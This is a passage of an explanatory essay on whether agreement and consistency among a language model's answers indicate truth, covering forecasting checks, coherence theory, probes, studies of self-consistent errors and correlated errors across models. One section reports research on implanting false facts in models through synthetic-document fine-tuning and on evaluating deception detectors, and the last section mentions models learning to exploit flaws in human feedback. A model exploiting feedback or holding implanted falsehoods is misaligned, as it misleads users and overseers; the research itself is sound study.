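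In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used this kind of result to argue that rational degrees of belief must be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the argument's premises are that accuracy is what makes a belief valuable and that it is irrational to have beliefs that are certain to be less accurate than some available alternative. The argument gives a good reason to avoid incoherence. But by the second half of the theorem, it gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecast to another, and the forecast in the third row is fully coherent.

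The guaranteed benefit is also fairly small. If the sum of the probabilities of A and not-A differs from 1 by d, moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers the score by d²/2. Since d can't exceed 1, the reduction is at most 0.5, on a score that can be as high as 2.

Inconsistency can be reasonable for yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose someone believes of each ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery with one winner that it will lose. Her beliefs can't all be true, but 99 of them are. Under the encyclopedia entry's scoring, each true belief earns +R and each false one −W, so she gets 99R − W. That is better than suspending judgment on every ticket, unless a false belief is at least 99 times as bad as a true one is good. Similarly, if an evaluator finds that the hundred claims in a model's long answer can't all be true, she has proved that at least one is false, but the answer may still be 99% accurate.

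### Checks on forecasting models

Forecasting is the obvious place to use these results, because the answer key doesn't exist until the events happen. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 with four kinds of check. The probabilities of an event and its negation had to add up to one, paraphrases had to get the same forecast, and quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre record, had to move that way over the years. The last check was Bayes' rule:

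$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$$

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the paraphrase tests, 16.0% of the one-way tests and 58.8% of the Bayes tests. Random variation between replies didn't explain most of these violations. When the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as with paraphrases. Each violation proved that there was an error in GPT-4's forecasts, even though the outcomes weren't yet known.

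They also ran consistency checks on chess programs, which play far better than any human. Leela Chess Zero was consistent in most positions, but in rare cases its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69 percentage points when they rotated or mirrored the board in a way that didn't affect the game. A system can therefore be excellent overall and still fail a consistency check badly.

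Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, expanded the set to ten checks and measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. They treated the model as a market maker that updates its prices under a logarithmic rule. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

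$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

A pair counts as a failure if V is at least 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of roughly 0.01, and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.18. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the negation checks.

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose answers were known to the researchers but postdated the models' training. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between the combined violation score and the forecasters' average squared error was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how violations were measured. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66. The researchers attribute this partly to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They note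 that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and they left out those that did worse than random guessing.

The correlation between violations and squared error varied a lot between checks. On the website questions, it was 0.92 for the simplest conditional check, which tests whether the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models with fewer violations tended to be less accurate.

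One reason may be that some checks are easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and one of the conditional checks. By their definitions, it passes seven of the ten. The three it fails include the two with the strongest overall correlations. Harder checks expose this forecaster, but no number of them would expose one that invents a detailed future and assigns 100% to everything that happens in it. The researchers expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. That is plausible, but a consistent model could still be wrong about the world.

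They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a set of related questions, moved its answers to the nearest consistent set and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

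This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which guarantees only that some repair improves the total score for the whole set of questions, but people usually want the answer to just one. In the earlier example, if A is true, the repair moves A's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the squared error on A from 0.04 to 0.16. The total error falls only because the error on not-A falls by more.

### Agreement as testimony

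Instead of comparing answers to related questions, an evaluator can ask the same question several times. Each reply is then like a witness, and agreement among witnesses is often good evidence. Suppose she asks a yes-or-no question, has no idea beforehand which answer is right, and gets the same answer k times. If each reply is independently right with probability r, all k are right with probability rᵏ and all are wrong with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. Since the replies agree, one of these has happened, so the probability that the agreed answer is right is:

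$$\frac{r^k}{r^k + (1-r)^k}$$

With r = 0.7, the probability of being right is 0.70 for one reply, 0.84 for two that agree and 0.986 for five that agree. With r = 0.5, it stays at 0.5 however many replies agree. With r = 0.3, it falls to 0.014 for five agreeing replies, so the evaluator would do better to believe the opposite.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", and argued that their agreement would be very unlikely unless the story were true, because each false witness could have told many different stories. Suppose a question has 101 equally likely answers and a model gets it right 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other 100. If two independent replies agree, they are right with probability 0.86. Errors about dates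 might be spread out like this, but errors from a popular misconception, such as the broken mirror in TruthfulQA, all give the same wrong answer.

Lewis thought that each witness needs at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that independent witnesses who agree closely enough would become believable even if none had any credibility alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof that Lewis was right, on the usual definitions. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. Assume that the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other. Assume also that neither report alone changes the probability of A. Then:

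$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A)$$

Agreement between witnesses is no evidence for A if their individual reports are no evidence for it, as in the case of r = 0.5 above. If each report does raise the probability of A, and the reports are conditionally independent, then two reports raise it more than one.

The comparison between witnesses and a language model's samples is doubtful because the samples may not be conditionally independent. A model that has learned the wrong launch date will probably give it repeatedly. Suppose a model has learned the right answer to 70% of questions and a wrong answer to the other 30%, and always repeats what it has learned. Then r, averaged over questions, is still 0.7, but an agreed answer is right with probability 0.7 however many times the evaluator asks.

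She usually won't know which case she is in. If she gives an even chance to full independence and to one shared source of error, five agreeing replies are right with probability:

$$\frac{0.5(0.7^5) + 0.5(0.7)}{0.5(0.7^5) + 0.5(0.7) + 0.5(0.3^5) + 0.5(0.3)} \approx 0.74$$

This is much closer to 0.7 than to 0.986, because unanimity is evidence of a shared source. Five independent replies would all agree only 17% of the time, while five replies from one source always do, so after seeing them agree she should put the chance of a shared source at about 85%. Under these assumptions, the probability peaks at 0.76 with three replies, then falls back towards 0.7 as more identical replies come in.

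Asking different models helps if they make different mistakes. Measuring how much their mistakes differ takes more than comparing their replies, because models can agree when they are all correct or when they share an error.

### Truth as coherence

All of this treats truth as separate from consistency. But according to the coherence theory of truth, a claim's truth consists in its coherence with a particular set of propositions. If that is right, a test that examines only the model's outputs could perhaps measure truth.

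The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes versions that differ over what coherence is and which set of propositions a true proposition must cohere with. If coherence is only consistency, the theory fails, because a set that doesn't mention Webb is consistent with a launch in 2019 and also with a launch in 2021, and the two can't both be true. Later versions require that the set entail the proposition, or that the set and the proposition help to explain each other. The set might contain what people now believe, what they would believe at the limit of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe. British idealists around 1900 found the theory natural because they thought of reality as something like a collection of beliefs, but few philosophers are idealists now.

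Bertrand Russell made the most famous objection to the coherence theory. William Stubbs, Bishop of Oxford, died in his bed in 1901. As The Philosophers' Magazine retells the argument, Russell pointed out that "Bishop Stubbs died on the gallows" could fit into a coherent story about his life, and so should count as true if coherence is enough. Coherentists reply that a true statement must cohere with beliefs people actually hold, and nobody believes the story in which the bishop hangs. Someone who accepted whatever he could imagine would also have to believe that Stubbs drowned at sea.

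This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help internal checks. The coherentist answers Russell's objection by requiring coherence with a particular set of beliefs, such as those people actually hold. An internal check uses whatever a model has produced, and a model can write a detailed and consistent life of Stubbs in which he is hanged. A coherentist would also call that account false, because it conflicts with what historians believe, but an evaluator would need outside evidence to find out what they believe.

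Critics also object that some truths don't cohere with anyone's beliefs. Jane Austen either wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she didn't, and presumably no one will ever have beliefs that settle which. Coherentists reply that this objection assumes a proposition can be true without cohering with any set of beliefs, which they deny. The dispute is hard to resolve, but an evaluator who only wants to know when Webb launched doesn't need to resolve it.

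Most modern coherentists make the weaker claim that beliefs can be justified by fitting together. Many also think this fit is a sign of truth, but not that truth consists in it. "Coherence" here means that the beliefs support each other, which requires more than not contradicting each other. This view faces two standard objections. The isolation objection is that it is unclear how relations among beliefs could provide information about the world outside them. The alternative-systems objection is that any coherent system could be contradicted by another that is equally coherent. The 32 answer patterns are a small example of this, at least for consistency.

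Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour called these "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, and Paul Thagard, in his theory of explanatory coherence, gives observation reports some acceptability of their own. Philosophers often classify such views as weak foundationalism, on which coherence can strengthen existing support but can't create it. Similarly, once an evaluator has confirmed Webb's launch date on NASA's page, she can use the consistency check to identify which claim is wrong, because any claim that contradicts the confirmed date is false.

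### The impossibility theorems

Even the weaker claim is hard to make exact. Philosophers wanted a numerical measure of coherence such that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure exists, and Erik Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. Both proofs assume that the reports are conditionally independent and that each has some credibility of its own, conditions that favour coherence. They also assume that the degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims and their combinations, not on who made the reports or how.

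Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three propositions where the first set is more likely to be true if the sources' reliability is low, and the second is more likely to be true if it is high. A measure based only on content ranks the two sets the same way whatever the reliability, so its ranking is wrong at some level of reliability.

Olsson considered two witnesses who both report A. Some measures of coherence give this agreement a different score depending on how probable A was beforehand. Olsson showed that for any such measure, there is an initial probability of the witnesses being reliable at which the more coherent case is less likely to be true.

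Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence shows how this can happen. It divides the probability that both reports are true by the probability that both would be true if they were unrelated, so for two reports of the same claim A it equals 1/P(A). Agreement on a less probable claim is therefore more coherent. If two independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time both report A, and A had a prior probability of 0.5, the coherence is 2 and A is now 84% likely. If the prior was 0.1, the coherence is 10 but A is only 38% likely.

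Philosophers have questioned several of the assumptions. Some object to letting the prior probability vary, as Olsson and this example do, rather than holding it fixed, as Bovens and Hartmann did. Michael Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence and doubts that coherence depends only on content. Others accept the theorems but think coherence is still useful. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost all the coherence measures in the literature. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues found that consistency in forecasters usually went with accuracy but did not guarantee it.

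An evaluator therefore can't rely on a score computed only from the content of a model's answers to rank sets of answers by their probability of being true, even when the sources are independent and fairly reliable. She also needs to know how reliable the sources are, which requires checking some of their answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

So far the checks have used only what a model writes. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues applied the same idea to the numbers inside a model, with a method called contrast-consistent search. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and recorded the model's internal activations as it processed each text. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the activations and output a probability p that the text is true. The training used no correct answers. For each pair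 of texts, the probe had to minimise this loss:

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so it is the negation check again. Answering 0.5 to everything would also make the first term zero, so the second term discourages this by adding a penalty of 0.25 per question. The hope was that a model internally represents which statements are true, and that a probe trained to find something with the consistency expected of truth would find that representation.

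In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the second term is zero as well. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, even if h depends only on the number of letters in the question.

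For the five questions from earlier, a probe has zero loss exactly when it produces one of the 32 consistent patterns, including the wholly false one. Training may still find a useful rule despite the theorem, because a simple probe can learn only rules that it can read from the activations, and truth may be among the easiest to read. But that depends on the model, and someone has to check it by comparing the probe's outputs with known answers.

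In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) take this as a reason to list accuracy separately from coherence. They propose four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that it guides what the model writes. They argue that coherence alone is too weak because too many other properties have it, such as being believed by most Westerners or being true in some other possible world. If a model has beliefs at all, the fact that many of them are true should also help to explain why it performs so well, and coherence can't provide that explanation.

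Herrmann and Levinstein don't think that accuracy is enough either. Researchers can only measure it on statements whose truth is already settled, and those can't distinguish a probe for "true" from a probe for "true and easy to verify online". In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the dataset included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A coherence check can catch that failure, and it also works on statements whose truth is unknown. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that rates both as 90% likely has certainly made a mistake.

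## How often consistent answers are wrong

A consistent set of answers can be entirely false, but how often this happens has to be measured. Researchers have done so by asking a model questions with known answers many times, or in many forms, and comparing the answers' agreement with their correctness. The results can look contradictory because they report two different quantities: the share of consistent answers that are wrong, and the share of wrong answers that are consistent.

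In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured the consistency and accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from professional finance exams and questions about financial tables. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering its options. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high.

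| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones about 34% of the time, so consistency was useful evidence that an answer was correct. But 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, because most answers were. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% and still keep most of the errors. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so asking again would not have exposed them.

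### Agreement on harder questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding found a much higher error rate on harder questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for 265,000 answers in total. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the others came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each set of 50 answers, Ding recorded what share gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct.

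Agreement and correctness had a positive rank correlation in all twelve comparisons, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. The full-size GPT-4.1 gave its most consistent answers on GPQA, where its agreement predicted correctness least well. It reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the GPQA results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement gave a user almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. That model was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time at high agreement.

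Part of the agreement between answers came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Its most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions.

A small check on Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

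The study has important limits. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's (0.89 against 0.82), although each model was right 48% of the time. Some GPQA questions also seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, so a few of the "errors" may be correct. The biggest limit is probably age, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the main study included no models trained to reason before answering.

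### Reasoning models and models of late 2026

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with and without reasoning to isolate its effect. When the smaller model gave two wrong answers to the same GPQA question, the two matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% of the time with it. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which made errors easier to mistake for knowledge.

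But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good way to rank answers. Althoubi measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of mathematics problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

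The closest measurement of how often consistent answers are wrong in models of late 2026 comes from changing the order of answer options. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three other language models on 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions, each with its options in eight different orders. GPT-6.1-sol made the same choice on 1,530 questions when the options were reversed. None of the six models scored above roughly 72%, so at least about 20% of those 1,530 choices were wrong. The paper also reports that answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were often wrong.

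They also showed that repeating a question word for word is a weak test. They tested twelve models built to pick an option without writing out an answer. Given the same question eight times, these models made the same choice every time on 92% to 100% of questions. When the order of the options changed, they went wrong at least once on 23% to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

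Newer models do better on some practical tasks. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer twelve times on 76 of the 93 items in one set of contracts, and 70 of those 76 answers were right. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 66 of the 77 items it answered consistently.

| Model and questions | What counts as consistent | Wrong overall | Wrong when consistent |
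|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, GPQA | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | At least 80% of 10 samples agree | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | At least 80% of 10 samples agree | 37% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, contracts | 12 identical answers | 19% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts | 12 identical answers | 15% | 8% |
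| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Score of at least 0.8 across versions | 9% | 6% |

Consistent answers were more accurate than average in every row, by 3 to 17 percentage points. But their error rate mostly rose with the model's overall error rate. An evaluator without an answer key doesn't know the overall error rate, so she can't tell from agreement alone whether her case resembles the first row or the last.

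### How a model can learn a consistent falsehood

A model may give the same wrong answer every time because its training text was consistently wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, so the wrong answers formed a coherent system.

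Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with every incorrect solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n}$$

Here c is the probability of the correct solution, and w₁ to wₙ are the probabilities of the n incorrect ones.

Half of the solutions in the training text were correct, so a model that reproduced the same mix would score 50%. A simpler test would compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one particular incorrect solution, but this test is too easy when the errors vary. If a model gives 50% to the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten incorrect ones, each incorrect solution gets 5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to produce an incorrect solution as the correct one.

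Against random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in the largest model, which had 86 million parameters, a tiny number by current standards. Against the coherent false rule, it got between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability, so the scores below 50% don't mean that the models favoured the falsehood. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, so the truth still had no advantage.

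The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule, the correct solution scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and more than 50% at every size. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear which features of a false rule matter.

Krestnikov also withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper: that more complicated false rules lose more probability, that the truth does worse than chance against a coherent rule, and that the advantage over random errors appears at every model size. In one of the experiments behind the first claim, replacing one false rule with two raised the correct solution's success on the simpler test from 47% to 79% because it split the errors into two groups. The correct solution's share of the probability stayed at about 48%.

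Further experiments suggest that predictability matters more than complexity. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution got about 55% to 57% against random errors. When a digit in the problem determined the error, so that a model could learn the pattern, the correct solution got only 43% to 45%. It was still more probable than the specific error the pattern selected. The experiment can't show whether the models had moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the true one.

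The share of training solutions that followed the coherent false rule also affected the results. When that share was 60%, the model rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of pairs. When it was 80%, the model did so in 90%.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and get much more training. Still, the result fits TruthfulQA, where popular misconceptions are as predictable as the truth.

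Researchers can also put a consistent falsehood into a model deliberately. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false fact for granted, and researchers train another model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared 25 models trained this way, on 10,000 documents per false fact, with models that received the false fact in the prompt after training meant to make them accept such facts. The models trained on documents held on to the false fact better when a user argued with them over several turns.

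*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines what makes this training work. The researchers had Claude revise the documents in different ways. The implanted belief became substantially stronger when the documents agreed more closely with the invented facts and stated them more directly. The documents' realism and the people and institutions they quoted mattered much less. As in Krestnikov's result, consistency across the training text had the largest effect.

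It is hard to show that a model really believes an implanted fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to test for this belief with the same methods they use for any other, and that the model may be playing a role or may accept the fact only in some contexts. This is a serious problem for a test of honesty, but a model that keeps repeating an implanted falsehood is untruthful and passes the consistency check whether or not it believes it.

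### The consistency dilemma

In the forecasting tests described earlier, more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite in medicine. In tests covering 491 concepts, they asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question.

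The researchers then measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. In the statistical model, a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

This relationship holds between models but not within them. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, its consistency on a medical concept no longer predicted its mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The finding therefore depends on comparing ten models that also differ in many other ways. Some of the apparent consistency may come from a tendency to answer yes, since a model that accepts every answer will also accept its own. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one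 test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges it. The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency, but it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

### Internal checks that find errors

The best-known internal check is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to flag answers that a model has made up. The method samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "25 December 2021" and "Christmas Day 2021" count as one answer. If a share p of the samples falls into each group c, the entropy is:

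$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy is a sign that the answer may be wrong. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, this use of entropy consistently detected errors better than the probabilities that models gave to individual words or word pieces. It also raised overall accuracy by letting a system answer only some of the questions.

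Farquhar and colleagues intended semantic entropy to detect only some errors, which they call confabulations and describe as "arbitrary and incorrect generations". If a model has learned a wrong date and gives it every time, the error isn't arbitrary, and the semantic entropy of its answers is 0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. The definition nearly guarantees this gap, since it selects errors on which the samples agree. More worryingly, larger models made fewer inconsistent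 errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

Changing the context can expose some errors that repetition misses. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) call a model cross-contextually consistent if its answers stay the same when an irrelevant sentence comes before the question. In one example, a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle preceded an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The researchers compared 30 answers drawn with irrelevant sentences added and 30 drawn without them.

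Across 16 models, this method had a higher AUROC than ordinary agreement on all six benchmarks. The AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.92 on arithmetic problems, from 0.79 to 0.82 on short factual questions, and from 0.58 to 0.60 on high-school statistics. The improvements are mostly small, and the statistics result is still not far above chance. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which models were often wrong but rarely changed their answers, and they suggest shared misconceptions as a cause. As they define their measure, a model that guesses at random both with and without the extra sentence would also score well, because its spread of answers doesn't change.

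### Errors that models share

Asking several different models may help catch an error that one model always makes, and Tan and colleagues found some support for this approach. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activations made these errors easier to detect.

Other studies found much more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 highly consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues expected if the models made mistakes independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models with the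 same developer or architecture.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both sensibly say 70% will have identical errors whatever the outcome.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

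$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the rate to 7.2%, while keeping it at 0.3 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% would reduce the rate to 6.1%. Using more accurate models can therefore help more than using more varied ones.

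Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families made little difference in practice. They tested 15 open-weight models, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly.

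The negation check can also be applied to pairs of models. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also accept "61 is larger than 72", they share an error, which the check can detect without an answer key. But if both accept only the false statement, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that both models accepted in their written answers were false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%.

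Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if agents' outputs depend on the truth only through a shared representation, no statistic computed from those outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from an incorrect one. For example, if every model had learned about the Webb telescope from the same text, which gave the launch date as 24 December, their answers would be the same whichever day it actually launched.

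Real models share less than this, but correlation still limits what a vote can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts k equally correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

By this measure, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

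A vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but some of those correct answers may have been guesses, because the questions were multiple choice. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found almost no multiple-choice GPQA questions that every model tested got wrong, but it did find some when the models had to write their own answers to the same material.

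### When agreement is informative

Agreement is most informative when wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In Ding's data, its correlation with correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where each question has a thousand possible answers, and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, where each has four. This difference is what the argument about independent witnesses predicts, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Agreement is also stronger evidence of correctness if it persists across changes in wording, context and option order, and if the model doesn't answer almost every question consistently.

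Agreement between answers is least informative when one wrong answer is common in the training text, when several models have learned from the same sources, or when the question itself biases models towards one option. These conditions are hard to recognise from the answers alone because they all produce high agreement.

Disagreement is easier to use than agreement. In the finance study, inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so an evaluator with limited time should check the inconsistent answers first. Agreement can also reduce computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once the answers converge used 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

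Before accepting consistent answers unchecked, an evaluator needs to know how often they are wrong for her model and subject. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating this from a small sample with known answers. If she looks up 100 randomly chosen consistent answers and finds six errors, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 13%. She would need a new sample for a different subject or model. When Althoubi fitted a confidence-scoring method to one family of models and used it on another, its calibration error was about 3.5 times that of the method fitted to the second family.

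## Consistency as a substitute for labels

Checking a sample of consistent answers shows how many are wrong only if someone knows the right answers. Nobody knows the answers to some questions, such as whether a new research idea is sound or whether a very long computer program is safe. Developers still need labels for such questions, because they train models partly on examples that people have labeled with verdicts such as "true" or "false". Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, point out that models can copy people's mistakes from these examples and learn to exploit flaws in people's feedback. They propose instead using the model's own labels, chosen because they are consistent with one another.

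They start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to be helpful or truthful. They think such a model already has a concept of truth, and that training only has to bring it out.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled examples, such as questions with proposed answers, and searches for a good set of True and False labels. It scores each set of labels in two ways.

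The first is mutual predictability. The program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records how probable the model finds the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

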